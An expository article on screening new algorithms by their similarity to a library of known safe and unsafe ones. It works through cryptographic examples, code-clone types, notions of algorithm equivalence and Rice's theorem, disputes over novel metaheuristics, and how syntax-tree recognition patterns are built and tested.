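# Screening new algorithms by their similarity to known safe and unsafe ones

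## What it means to screen an algorithm against known ones

Similarity screening classifies a new algorithm as safe or unsafe by comparing it with algorithms that people have already classified. An algorithm is a procedure for solving a stated problem, such as sorting a list or encrypting a message, and an implementation is a particular program that carries it out. The screener keeps a pattern library, which is a collection of descriptions of known algorithms, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Software finds the entry most similar to the new algorithm and gives the algorithm that entry's label. If no entry is similar enough, the software reports that instead.

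Comparing a new algorithm with known ones is attractive because it is quick. *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them* (Näther and Hirsch, 2026) describes a scanner, built to find cryptography in software, that went through 57,610 files in under six minutes. Judging an algorithm on its merits is slow, and experts get it wrong. MITRE's *CWE-327*, the entry on broken and risky cryptography in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that even designs by accomplished cryptographers have been broken.

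Several fields do this, at least in part. Software engineers use clone detectors to find duplicated code, mostly for maintenance. In a study by Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy (2025), *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension*, some programmers suggested using a tool that named the algorithms in their code to find errors or replace home-made code with a library. Antivirus products compare files with signatures, which are stored patterns that identify known malware, and companies that make DNA to order compare requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms. Analysts also search compiled programs for cryptography. *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (Bin Junaid, 2026) reports that for two decades tools have located AES, the US government's standard cipher, by the fixed bytes of one of its tables. Cryptography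 makes the best running example because standards bodies and vendors publish their verdicts on individual algorithms.

### The procedure

Screening begins with choosing a representation, the form in which the software compares programs. This may be the raw text, a syntax tree (the program's grammatical structure), a data-flow graph (how values pass between operations), a vector of numbers, or a record of what the program does when it runs. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing, so the result is an estimate under any representation.

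*Exploring the Effectiveness of Abstract Syntax Tree Patterns for Algorithm Recognition* (Neumüller, Straub and colleagues, 2026) describes recognizing algorithms by matching patterns against a program's syntax tree. Its pattern for splitting a number into prime factors matches code with a loop, a second loop inside it whose condition contains a division or a remainder, and an assignment inside the second loop that changes the number being divided. Wildcards let the search skip other code in between, such as a line that writes to a log.

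The software then compares the new algorithm with every entry in the library. A pattern like the one just described gives only a yes or a no, but many methods give a similarity score, which measures how close the new item is to the entry. The screener sets a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. Bin Junaid's tool shows why the threshold is usually below a perfect score. It looks for two recent standards meant to withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM (for agreeing on a secret key) and ML-DSA (for digital signatures), by counting how many of the fixed constants each one needs are present in a program. The programmers of the ML-DSA reference code set one unused entry in its table of constants to zero, so the code scores 255 out of 256 and would be rejected if the threshold were 256.

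Written out, the rule is short. Let *x* be the new item, *s*(*x*, *a*) its similarity to library entry *a*, and *t* the threshold. Find the entry *a*\* with the highest score. If *s*(*x*, *a*\*) is at least *t*, return the label of *a*\*; otherwise return no label. That leaves three possible outcomes:

- "matches unsafe"
- "matches safe"
- "matches nothing"

The similarity score measures only how closely a new algorithm resembles a known one. The information about danger comes from the known algorithm's label, which somebody assigned earlier and for other reasons. Näther and Hirsch's scanner keeps the two separate. One set of rules detects, for example, that a program uses the hash function MD5, and another records that using MD5 to protect data against tampering is a known weakness.

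### A toy library

A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message into an unreadable one and back. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint, so a later change to the data changes the fingerprint.

| Entry | Kind | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AES | cipher | safe |
| ChaCha20 | cipher | safe |
| SHA-256 | hash function | safe |
| DES | cipher | unsafe |
| RC4 | cipher | unsafe |
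| MD5 | hash function | unsafe |

Most of these labels follow published rulings. MITRE lists DES and MD5 among algorithms that experts once thought strong but that attackers can now break in days or hours. It names AES as the replacement for DES and gives SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, as a sound choice of hash function. *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015) banned RC4 from TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, because researchers had found biases in RC4's output that let them recover a text encrypted many times over, and the attack was close to practical. ChaCha20 is widely used today, but its "safe" label is an assumption of the example.

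A library of this sort is useful because algorithms stay in use after they are known to be unsafe. Eleven years after the ban on RC4 in TLS, Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) announced that Kerberos, a login protocol for Windows networks, would change its default to AES, because attackers could still obtain tickets encrypted with RC4 and try to crack the passwords offline. The six entries are also realistic, since Bin Junaid describes an open-source detector with rules that cover all of them.

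The labels apply to algorithms, regardless of what a program uses them for. The Windows version of a ransomware family named Kyber, which Bin Junaid discusses, encrypts victims' files with AES-256 and protects the key with ML-KEM, so all of its cryptography would match "safe".

### Three submissions, and the clone types

Suppose that three items now come in: RC4 with all its variables renamed, MD5 rewritten from scratch, and a cipher that nobody has catalogued. How the first two fare depends on how far the rewriting went, and researchers on code clones have a scale for that. The usual definitions, as given in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020), are these:

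- **Type 1:** identical code, apart from spacing, layout and comments.
- **Type 2:** identical structure, with different names or literal values as well.
- **Type 3:** similar code, with statements added, removed or changed.
- **Type 4:** dissimilar code that performs the same or a similar function.

Types 1 and 2 are precisely defined, but researchers disagree about how much similarity types 3 and 4 require. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) adds that the word "clone" has no formal definition. BigCloneEval, a widely used test collection of Java code, avoids this problem by sorting pairs into bands by how much syntax they share. All pairs below 50% go into a single band, labelled weak type 3 or type 4.

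The renamed RC4 is a type 2 clone. A comparison of raw text would miss some of the similarity, but any method that ignores names treats the two programs as identical, so the screen returns "matches unsafe". Existing tools detect such clones easily. Neumüller and colleagues compared their patterns with four clone detectors on BigCloneEval, and all five methods found every type 1 and type 2 pair for Bubble Sort, a simple sorting method.

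The rewritten MD5 is harder to recognize. A programmer who starts from the published specification will choose different loops, split the work into different functions and perhaps use another language, so the result is probably type 4 or a distant type 3. On Bubble Sort pairs with less than half their syntax in common, the best of the four clone detectors found 3%, while the hand-written patterns found 92%. But on Binary Search, a method for looking up an item in a sorted list, the patterns found only 4% of such pairs. Neumüller and colleagues suspect that they built the pattern from too few examples and overlooked a common variant.

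However, MD5 adds a fixed series of constants to the data, and these survive rewriting because a program with other constants would compute a different function. Bin Junaid notes more generally that an algorithm which depends on stored constants leaves a fingerprint that ordinary compilation cannot remove. A search for MD5's constants should therefore return "matches unsafe" however the programmer arranged the code, unless the program calculates the constants when it runs instead of storing them. RC4 has no comparable table of constants, so a screen that looked only for constants would catch the rewritten MD5 but miss the renamed RC4, even though the renamed algorithm would ordinarily be easier to detect.

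A screen should return "matches nothing" for the uncatalogued cipher, but it will not always do so. *Where's Crypto?* (Meijer, Moonsamy and Wetzels, 2020) describes a tool that searches compiled programs for the data-flow graphs of cryptographic algorithms. Its signature for AES also matched three other ciphers, CAST, ARIA and SM4, because they use lookup tables much as AES does. With the toy library, the tool would have returned "matches safe" for all three, although the library contains none of them. Nothing in the test suggests that these three are weak, but a weak cipher built on similar tables could have been labelled safe for the same reason.

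### Two kinds of error

A false negative is an unsafe item that the screen lets through, and a false positive is a safe item that it flags. Studies of recognition tools rarely report errors in terms of safety. They report recall, the share of real instances that the tool found, and precision, the share of its matches that were correct. Neumüller and colleagues' pattern for the greatest common divisor found 14 of 23 known implementations and also matched 26 other pieces of code, though some of those may be unlabelled implementations. Their Binary Search pattern found 92 of 403 known implementations.

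If a screen misidentifies an algorithm as another known one, the verdict is wrong only when the two have different safety labels. Misidentifying RC4 as MD5 doesn't change the verdict, because both are labelled unsafe. Misidentifying RC4 as ChaCha20, which is labelled safe, produces a false negative, and the reverse error produces a false positive. If the screen doesn't recognise an algorithm at all, the verdict depends on the default rule for items that match nothing. A lenient rule lets an unrecognised DES through, while a strict rule blocks an unrecognised AES.

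"False positive" and "false negative" also swap meanings depending on the purpose of the search, so published error rates are easy to misread. Bin Junaid considers an auditor who must confirm that a supplier has really moved to ML-KEM. The more serious mistake is to report ML-KEM when it is absent, because the auditor then certifies a program that still relies on the old cryptography. Bin Junaid counts this as a false positive because the tool is looking for an approved algorithm. In a screen for unsafe algorithms, the same mistake is a false negative. The tool's scoring is designed to avoid this error, even at the risk of more missed detections, because a missed detection only leads to further scrutiny.

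### Four degrees of novelty

"New" can mean several things, and a library entry is worth less the further the newcomer departs from it.

The closest match is a new implementation of a known algorithm, like the renamed RC4 and the rewritten MD5. The verdict on the known algorithm applies in full, and the only difficulty is recognizing the algorithm. That verdict does not cover faults in the particular program. Näther and Hirsch classify the Heartbleed bug, a flaw in certain versions of the OpenSSL library, separately from design weaknesses such as the choice of MD5.

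A new member of a known class is a different algorithm with a familiar structure. Most secret commercial ciphers fit this description, and Meijer and colleagues wrote class signatures for them, which describe the structure that a whole family shares. They tested the signatures on eleven proprietary algorithms, including the ciphers of a common transit card and several car keys, and ten were placed in the expected class. But a class match does not show whether an algorithm is safe. RC4 is banned from TLS and ChaCha is in good standing, yet both matched the same signature because they fill an internal store with scrambled data, use it up as key material and then refill it. A match shows an analyst where to look and what kind of algorithm is there, which is what the tool's designers intended.

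A screen can also misjudge new combinations of known parts. Triple DES applies DES three times, and when NIST, the US standards institute, withdrew DES from government use, it still permitted DES as a component of Triple DES. A screen that found DES inside such a program and flagged the program as unsafe would have identified the part correctly but misjudged the program. A screen can also pass a program that uses a safe part in an unsafe way. AES encrypts data in blocks, and in the arrangement known as ECB it encrypts each block on its own, so identical blocks produce identical output and patterns in the message show through. NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024), a public draft, proposed to retire ECB for keeping data confidential while AES itself remained approved. If a screen's library listed ciphers but not the ways of using them, the screen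 would label a program that used AES in ECB "matches safe".

The algorithms least similar to known ones are those based on a new principle. ML-KEM, for example, is based on the geometry of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while the public-key methods it is meant to replace rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a related problem. Scanners built to find the older methods have nothing to compare ML-KEM with, and Bin Junaid reports that they return no answer when used to check whether a program contains it. ML-KEM is an approved standard, but the scanners would also return no answer for a worthless scheme based on an equally unfamiliar principle.

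## When two algorithms count as the same

To treat a rewritten MD5 as MD5, a screener needs a rule for when two programs implement the same algorithm. Several such rules exist, and they give different results even for a one-line function.

### Four notions of equivalence

Sohail and Ali (2025), in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, describe four notions. From the strictest to the loosest, two programs count as equivalent if they have:

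- **identical text**, symbol for symbol
- **identical syntax trees**, so that layout and comments no longer matter
- **identical instructions** after compilation (for Python, the bytecode that the interpreter executes)
- **identical outputs** for every input

On any one machine, two programs that meet one of these conditions also meet those below it, but they may not meet those above it. In one of Sohail and Ali's examples, a function searches thousands of values of *n* and *x* for solutions to 2ⁿ − 7 = *x*² and returns the largest *x*, which is 181. Another function just returns 181. The two functions always give the same output even though their instructions have almost nothing in common.

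A second example checks whether three whole numbers can be the sides of a right-angled triangle. Here it is, slightly adapted, with four small edits:

```python
def triple(a, b, c):                      # original
    return a**2 + b**2 == c**2

def triple(p, q, r):                      # renamed variables
    return p**2 + q**2 == r**2

def triple(a, b, c):                      # dead code
    unused = factorial(a) + factorial(b)
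    return a**2 + b**2 == c**2

def triple(a, b, c):                      # intermediate variable
    total = a**2 + b**2
    return total == c**2

def triple(a, b, c):                      # reordered addition
    return b**2 + a**2 == c**2
```

Sohail and Ali's verdicts on these edits, and on a change in numerical precision, are as follows:

| Change | Text | Syntax tree | Instructions | Outputs |
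|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | differs | same | same | same |
| Add dead code | differs | differs | depends on compiler | same |
| Add an intermediate variable | differs | differs | depends on compiler | same |
| Reorder additions | differs | differs | differs | same |
| Change numerical precision | same | same | same | may differ |

Python's syntax tree stores variable names, so the renamed version matches only if the comparison ignores them. The compiler matters for dead code because some compilers delete calculations that never affect the result, but the standard Python compiler would keep the factorials. In the last row, the same text runs on a machine that stores fewer digits.

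A tool can undo some of these edits before comparing algorithms by ignoring names, deleting dead code and replacing intermediate variables with the expressions that define them. Reordering is harder to undo because the tool must determine which operations can be swapped without changing the result. Even regrouping a sum can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place.

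Only the test of identical outputs still gives a match after all four edits to the code, and it suits some safety labels well. RC4 was dropped from TLS because of biases in its output, and any program with the same outputs has the same biases. But the test is too loose for a label that depends on how an algorithm works. Bubble Sort and mergesort return the same sorted lists, but Bubble Sort is much slower, and a server that used it on millions of records would become too slow to use.

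### Why no program can decide equivalence in general

There is also no general way to check whether two programs always give identical outputs. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does rather than how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Gives the same outputs as MD5" is one such property, so no tool can correctly determine for every program whether it computes MD5.

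The proof works by contradiction. Suppose somebody had written a function `same(P, Q)` that always said correctly whether two programs give the same outputs. Take any program `M` and any input `w`, and write:

```python
def P(x):
    M(w)
    return 0

def Q(x):
    return 0
```

If `M` stops on `w`, `P` returns 0 for every `x`, as `Q` does. If `M` runs forever, `P` never returns. So `same(P, Q)` would determine whether `M` stops on `w`, for any `M` and `w`.

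Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If such a halting checker existed, it could be used to build a program *D* that takes the text of a program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. *D* then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, *D* would stop exactly when it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so neither the halting checker nor `same` can exist. Fred Cohen later used a similar argument to show that no program can detect every computer virus.

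Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a program's text, syntax tree or compiled instructions, which a tool can compare mechanically. It also doesn't rule out proving that two particular programs are equivalent, or building a tool that sometimes answers "don't know".

### What remains possible

If the set of inputs is finite and both programs finish, a tester can run them on every input and compare the results. But there can be far too many inputs to test. AES with its shortest key takes a 128-bit key and a 128-bit block of data, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs. In practice the tester tries a sample, and a program that behaved like AES except under one secret key would almost certainly pass.

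Another way out is to restrict the kind of algorithm. Lessard and Udell (2025), in *Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms*, do this for a family of optimisation methods, which look for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly measuring its slope and taking a step. Here are three of their examples, where *g* is the slope at a point:

```
A:  x[k+1] = 3x[k] − 2x[k−1] + (1/5) g(2x[k−1] − x[k])
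B:  x[k+1] = 2x[k] − x[k−1] − (1/10) g(2x[k] − x[k−1])
C:  y[k+1] = y[k] − (1/5) g(y[k])
```

Method C is gradient descent, the textbook method of stepping downhill. Substituting *y*[*k*] for 2*x*[*k*−1] − *x*[*k*], the point where A measures the slope, turns A's rule into C's. With suitable starting values, the two methods measure the slope at exactly the same points, even though A looks much more like B, which is a different algorithm.

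Lessard and Udell's software, LINNAEUS, automates such comparisons. It reduces each method to a formula, called a transfer function, that describes how the method's measurements depend on earlier results, and then checks whether the formulas are equal. This test shows that NIDS and Exact Diffusion, two methods for networks of computers derived from different ideas, are the same algorithm. LINNAEUS only handles methods whose updates are linear and follow the same rule at each step, which rules out even gradient descent with a shrinking step size.

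Most screening tools have to handle more varied code, so they give only an approximate answer, such as the overlap between two data-flow graphs or the distance between two vectors. This leaves open which definition of sameness these measures approximate.

### The objection that no single definition will do

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of "the same algorithm" that is stricter than computing the same function but still allows for different programming languages. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition exists.

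The main example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while most modern textbooks divide and keep the remainder. For 48 and 18, the subtraction version produces 30, 12 and then 6, while the division version produces 12 and then 6. A third version takes the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. Since 48 is 6 away from 54, a multiple of 18, this version reaches 6 in one step. Mathematicians call all three "the Euclidean algorithm", though they differ in speed and the subtraction version would suit a child who hasn't learned to divide.

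The choice of representation can determine by accident whether two algorithms count as the same. On a Turing machine, a minimal mathematical model of a computer, a programmer who wrote numbers as rows of strokes would naturally divide by repeated subtraction. Euclid's version and the textbook version would then be the same program.

Blass and colleagues think that purpose matters more than personal taste. When one program's output is another's input, a programmer can store the whole intermediate result, which is fast but takes memory, or recompute each character when the second program needs it, which saves memory but takes much longer. Someone programming a large computer may regard the difference as an implementation detail, but on a small device it may determine whether the program can run.

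They also doubt that sameness is transitive, as any equivalence relation must be. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the piles. With a single pile this is insertion sort, and with one paper per pile it is mergesort. Changing the pile size gradually gives a chain of methods from one to the other. Many people would call any two neighbouring methods in the chain the same algorithm, but few would say that insertion sort and mergesort are the same.

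A series of small changes could mislead a screen. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each block in ten rounds. Removing one round at a time barely changes the code at each step, but a version with only one round is trivial to break. If a screener added every accepted variant to the library as "safe", each version could pass because it resembled the one before.

The objection applies to an all-purpose definition, though, and a screener has a particular purpose. Blass and colleagues expect any worthwhile notion of sameness to be adapted to some use. For screening, two algorithms should count as the same if the new one shares the property that led to the known one's label, such as a bias in the output, a short key or a slow worst case. None of the four notions measures this directly, and a screener can apply the test only if the library records the reason for each label.

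### The EMOC measure

Sohail and Ali don't try to define sameness once and for all. Their measure, EMOC, turns each program into a list of numbers, and programs with similar lists count as similar algorithms. The name stands for its four components:

- **Evaluation.** Run two programs on the same sample of inputs. The value is 0 if all their outputs agree and 1 if any differ.
- **Memory.** Run a program on inputs of increasing size and divide each memory reading by the previous one. Ten sizes give nine ratios.
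- **Operations.** Count the basic operations in the program, such as additions and multiplications, without regard to their order.
- **Complexity.** Calculate the same ratios as for memory, but from running times.

Ratios cancel out differences in overall speed. When a list doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 items, bubble sort takes roughly four times as long on any computer, while mergesort takes about 2.2 times as long. The samples include inputs known to make a given algorithm especially slow, since random sampling might miss them.

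To test the measure, Sohail and Ali collected 350 Python implementations of algorithms for sorting a list, searching a list or testing whether a number is prime. They checked each program by hand. They then clustered the sorting programs with K-means, a standard method that divides points into a chosen number of groups by closeness. The groups matched the programmers' own labels with 79.1% accuracy.

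The evaluation component cannot have helped, because all correct sorting programs give the same outputs. So the result suggests that memory, operations and running time together carry information about which algorithm a program uses. It is hard to say how much, because Sohail and Ali do not state how many of the 350 programs sort lists. If a third of them do, the usual margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. They also report no score for a simpler method, such as counting operations alone, so the test does not show whether all the components are needed.

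Screening is also harder than the task in the test. Sohail and Ali gave K-means the number of algorithms in advance, and K-means puts every program into some group, so it can't identify a program that matches none of them. The programs were short, correct and all written in Python, and nobody had tried to disguise them.

Ciphers would probably be harder still. AES, DES and RC4 all take about twice as long to encrypt twice as much data, and none needs much extra memory, so two of the four components would do little to distinguish them. Given the same keys and messages, the evaluation component would recognise a faithful rewriting of AES, but it would return 1 for any two different ciphers, however similar their designs. An ordinary edit, such as adding dead code, can change the remaining component, the count of operations.

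### Grey wolves and particle swarms

Researchers in optimisation have argued for years about whether certain metaheuristics are new. Metaheuristics are general methods for finding good solutions to problems too hard to solve exactly, and many are named after animals. Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, in *Beyond metaphors* (2026), say there are over 500 metaphor-based methods and regard most of them as old techniques under new names.

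The older technique in many of these disputes is particle swarm optimisation, which dates from 1995. A swarm of candidate solutions, called particles, moves through the space of possible answers. Each particle is drawn towards the best point it has found and the best point its neighbours have found. In the grey wolf optimizer, published in 2014, the three best candidates are called the "alpha", "beta" and "delta" wolves, and the other candidates move towards them.

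In *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) rewrote the six methods in ordinary mathematical terms and compared them part by part with older ones. The grey wolf rule calculates three points, one from each leading wolf, and moves every other wolf to the average of those points. A 2011 version of particle swarm also averages three points: the particle's present position, one based on its own best result and one based on its neighbours' best. They concluded that none of the six methods contains a new idea. Five reuse ideas from particle swarm, and the antlion method reuses ideas from evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s. They think the new vocabulary is a main reason other researchers did not notice this at once. By June 2022 the grey wolf paper had 8,468 citations.

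None of the four notions of equivalence would support this conclusion, because the text, syntax tree, instructions and outputs all differ. The wolves all follow the same three leaders and move to an average, whereas each particle uses its own information and moves to a random point around the average. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues mean that the components and the idea behind them are the same, much as Euclid's algorithm stays the same with division in place of subtraction.

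In *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026) argue that claims that one algorithm "is" another need evidence from behaviour, though they don't defend the many new names. Their framework runs one method and records, among other things, how spread out the swarm is and how far each member travels. It then starts a second method from the same positions and adjusts its settings to imitate the first as closely as it can. The two count as equivalent if their records differ by less than 1% on a standard measure of similarity. In experiments with particle swarm, firefly and bat methods, they found such a match hard or even impossible to reach with limited computing power.

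That result is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. A limited search can miss settings that would have produced a match, and the experiments used a single, very simple test function. Fister and colleagues' own algebra also points the other way in one case. In the firefly method, each firefly moves towards brighter ones, and the attraction fades with distance. If the fading is switched off and every firefly heads for the brightest, the rule becomes

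*x* + β(*g* − *x*) + noise,

where *g* is the best position found and β is the strength of the attraction. A simplified version of particle swarm uses the rule (1 − β)*x* + β*g* + noise, which is the same expression rearranged. These two methods are identical although one is about fireflies and the other about particles. The full firefly method, in which the attraction does fade, is not identical to either.

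Some researchers want journals to screen for this. In *Metaphor-based metaheuristics, a call for action* (2022), Aranha, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues published an open letter, signed by more than 90 researchers, asking editors for guidelines to detect and stop papers with no scientific value. But *Beyond metaphors* reports that the number of new methods has kept growing. Kamran's *Safeguarding Science with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a student project that compares a new method's pseudocode with an existing library of metaheuristics at four levels, from surface wording to meaning.

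The choice of what to compare matters here too. *A survey on pioneering metaheuristic algorithms between 2019 and 2024* (2025) pairs recent methods with older ones that they resemble, but some of its reasons are very general. For example, it matches a method named after coatis with one named after social spiders because both rely on social interactions, which would also be true of a great many other swarm methods.

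Even a convincing match with a known algorithm would not establish how well a new one works. According to a reconstruction by Camacho-Villalón and colleagues, the first version of the grey wolf algorithm tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions, and its designers fixed this by adding one random term that shrinks as the search goes on. The two versions have nearly the same components, but a judgment about the first version's performance would have been wrong for the second.

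## How a library of safe and unsafe algorithms is built

Someone describes an algorithm for a pattern library by collecting examples of it, deciding which features define it, writing those features as a pattern and testing the pattern on labelled code. Others, such as a standards body or the researchers who published an attack, usually judge whether the algorithm is safe, and that judgment can change while the pattern stays the same.

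### From example code to a pattern

To build the syntax-tree patterns described earlier, Neumüller and colleagues searched coding and question-and-answer sites for a reference implementation of each algorithm and wrote a pattern for its key features. They then checked the pattern's score on the test code and, for some algorithms, searched for a second or third example. They took no examples from the test code and did not read it until the final evaluation was over.

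Choosing the features takes judgement. Names are the easiest to use, since programmers tend to name code after what it does. In a follow-up, *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (Neumüller, Boll and colleagues, 2026), the loosest pattern for Bubble Sort accepted any method that contained "bubble" or "sort", or at least three common words such as "arr", "temp" and "size". Across seven algorithms, patterns this loose missed only 18 of 1,041 implementations, but on average only 13% of their matches were correct.

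Names are also a problem for a safety screen because anyone can change them, and they can be misleading. Neumüller and colleagues tested how well three language models identified algorithms, then repeated the test with random names in the code. The models were more accurate overall with the random names, possibly because they no longer mistook a method for Bubble Sort when it was merely called "sort".

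An algorithm's structure stays the same when the names in its code are changed. The follow-up's structural pattern for Bubble Sort is a loop inside a loop, with an if-statement that copies an element of a list. The pattern for transposing a matrix, which means swapping its rows and columns, is identified by an assignment that uses the same two positions on both sides in opposite order.

### The prime-factors pattern in detail

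The pattern for prime factors, outlined earlier, searches for Java code like this:

```java
List<Integer> factors(int n) {
    var primes = new LinkedList<Integer>();
    for (int i = 2; i <= n; i++) {
        while (n % i == 0) {
            primes.add(i);
            n = n / i;
        }
    }
    return primes;
}
```

Given 12, the method divides by 2 twice, which leaves 3, and then divides by 3, so it returns 2, 2 and 3. In simplified notation, the pattern is:

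```
method:
    *
    loop whose condition uses < or <= :
        loop whose condition uses NUM % INDEX or NUM / INDEX :
            *
            assignment to NUM, with INDEX somewhere on the right
            *
    *
    return (optional)
```

Each asterisk is a wildcard that skips any number of statements, including none. The one at the top skips the line that creates the list, and the one in the inner loop skips the line that adds to it. Both are needed because some programs print the factors instead of storing them. Such programs may also return nothing, so the return statement is optional. Another kind of wildcard lets INDEX appear anywhere in the expression on the right of the assignment, so the pattern matches both `n = n / i` and the shorter `n /= i`.

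NUM and INDEX are bindings. When the software reaches the condition `n % i == 0`, it binds NUM to `n` and INDEX to `i`, and each name can then stand only for that variable. The assignment must therefore change the number that the condition tested. Without bindings, the pattern would also match a printing routine that checks whether a line number is a multiple of the page length and then adds one to the page count.

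Alternatives cover different ways of writing the same step. "Loop" in the pattern stands for any of Java's four kinds of loop. Some programs list each prime factor only once, using an `if` in place of the inner loop, and the pattern's author can add that version as another alternative. But the broader pattern would accept some faulty code, because it matches the method's structure without checking its answers. If the example above had `if` instead of `while`, it would correctly return 2 and 3 for 12, but for 8 it would return 2 and 4, and 4 is not prime.

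To find a match, the software compares the pattern with the syntax tree piece by piece and keeps track of every possibility. At the top of the example, the wildcard could skip nothing, the first statement, the first two or all three, but only skipping the first leads to a match. The number of possibilities can grow very quickly. Five of the six patterns in the study ran in under a minute, but the one for Binary Search took over ten minutes and produced about 20 million partial matches. A few methods, hundreds of lines long and with many variables, caused most of the delay because the software tried every combination of bindings.

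### Testing the patterns on labelled code

Neumüller and colleagues tested their patterns on the parts of BigCloneEval that contain six algorithms. People had already labelled the methods by hand, so the researchers could check the software's matches against those labels. The last column of the table gives the score of Code Llama, a language model, on the same test.

| Algorithm | Implementations found | Other matches | F1 of pattern | F1 of Code Llama |
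|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime factors | 18 of 21 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Greatest common divisor | 14 of 23 | 26 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fibonacci numbers | 212 of 212 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Palindrome test | 158 of 168 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Bubble Sort | 162 of 167 | 42 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Binary Search | 92 of 403 | 44 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

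For prime factors, 18 of the pattern's 23 matches were correct, so precision is 0.78. The pattern found 18 of the 21 implementations, so recall is 0.86, and F1 is 0.82. A large gap between precision and recall lowers F1. Binary Search has a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.23, so its F1 is 0.34, well below their ordinary average of 0.45.

The average F1 across the six algorithms is 0.74. The true figure may be higher, because some matches counted as errors may be real implementations that were missed by the keyword searches used to build the collection. But the perfect score for Fibonacci numbers is largely due to the collection, which contains only very similar, recursive versions. The pattern does not cover versions that use a loop, so a different collection could give a much lower score.

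The hand-made labels are also imperfect. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* reports that a single person labelled 88% of the methods in BigCloneBench, the collection behind BigCloneEval. Two reviewers re-examined 779 methods from BigCloneBench and agreed that 219 did not perform the named task at all. One method labelled "transpose a matrix" actually calculated distances between points. None of the 219 was labelled as one of the six algorithms in the table, but this is only mildly reassuring because at most 18 of the 779 methods were.

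Clone detectors can also recognise algorithms, by searching for code that resembles a reference implementation. They report pairs of similar methods, so Neumüller and colleagues converted their own patterns' results into pairs for comparison, and counted a pair only when a pattern found both methods. The patterns had an average recall of 0.62, compared with 0.20 for the best of four clone detectors. However, people had written a pattern for each algorithm, while the clone detectors had no such help.

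The labels are least reliable for pairs. BigCloneBench counts any two methods that perform the same task as a pair, even if it is a small part of each. The re-examination estimated that in 93.9% of the least similar pairs, the two methods do not share a main purpose. Of the nine sampled pairs that involved the six algorithms, five did share one. The gap between 0.62 and 0.20 is large enough that patterns are probably better at finding rewritten code, but neither figure is precise.

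The comparison with Code Llama is now mainly of historical interest because the model dates from 2023 and the study used its smallest version, with seven billion parameters. It produced far too many false positives. For example, it found 396 of the 403 binary searches but also flagged 9,226 other methods. Its average F1 was 0.35. In the follow-up, three models from 2024, now also two years old, scored between 0.67 and 0.70 with a simple question and up to 0.78 with worked examples. The higher score is about the same as the patterns' score, although the follow-up test included a seventh algorithm. Using patterns to rule out most of the code before a model classified the rest raised the score to as much as 0.81.

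### Why the Binary Search pattern failed

Binary Search accounts for 311 of the 338 implementations that the six patterns missed. To find a value in a sorted list, the algorithm checks the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats. Neumüller and colleagues wrote the Binary Search pattern from two reference implementations. The pattern required a midpoint calculation, a loop or a recursive call, and a fully specified test comparing the value with the current item.

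Binary searches can test the middle item in different ways. Some check at every step whether it equals the value, while others check only whether it is smaller and test for equality at the end. Neumüller and colleagues do not say which variant their pattern missed, but their follow-up supports their suspicion that the pattern was too strict. In the follow-up, they used eight examples per algorithm, and the new binary search pattern required only the midpoint calculation and a loop or recursion. On one part of the collection, the strict pattern missed 218 of 282 binary searches. The looser patterns missed 99 implementations across all seven algorithms, so they must have found at least 119 binary searches that the strict pattern missed.

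The failure also affected exact copies. The clone detectors found 97% to 100% of the pairs of identical binary searches, while the pattern found 23%. A clone detector can match two copies of any code, however unusual, but a pattern that misses one copy will miss all the others. Storing some reference code alongside each pattern would therefore catch copies of variants that the pattern's author did not anticipate.

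More examples help, but somebody still has to find them and decide what they have in common. Neumüller and colleagues tried to generate patterns automatically from several implementations, and some of the results were good. Choosing which details to generalise was difficult because there are so many combinations to try.

Tests also need good counterexamples. The follow-up gave language models examples of code that did not contain the algorithm in question, and near misses, such as insertion sort for Bubble Sort, generally helped more than unrelated code. Near misses are likely to be more useful when people test patterns too, since a pattern that rejects a password generator may still accept every method with two nested loops.

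### How broad an entry should be

An entry can describe one implementation, one algorithm or a whole class of algorithms. Entries for single implementations are easy to make, because they consist of stored code, and they rarely match the wrong thing. But they stop working as the code changes. On binary searches that shared between 50% and 70% of their syntax, the best clone detector found 11% of pairs, and even the faulty pattern found 31%. Narrow entries are still right for some verdicts. An entry for the Heartbleed bug that matched every program doing the same job as OpenSSL would mark the sound ones as unsafe too.

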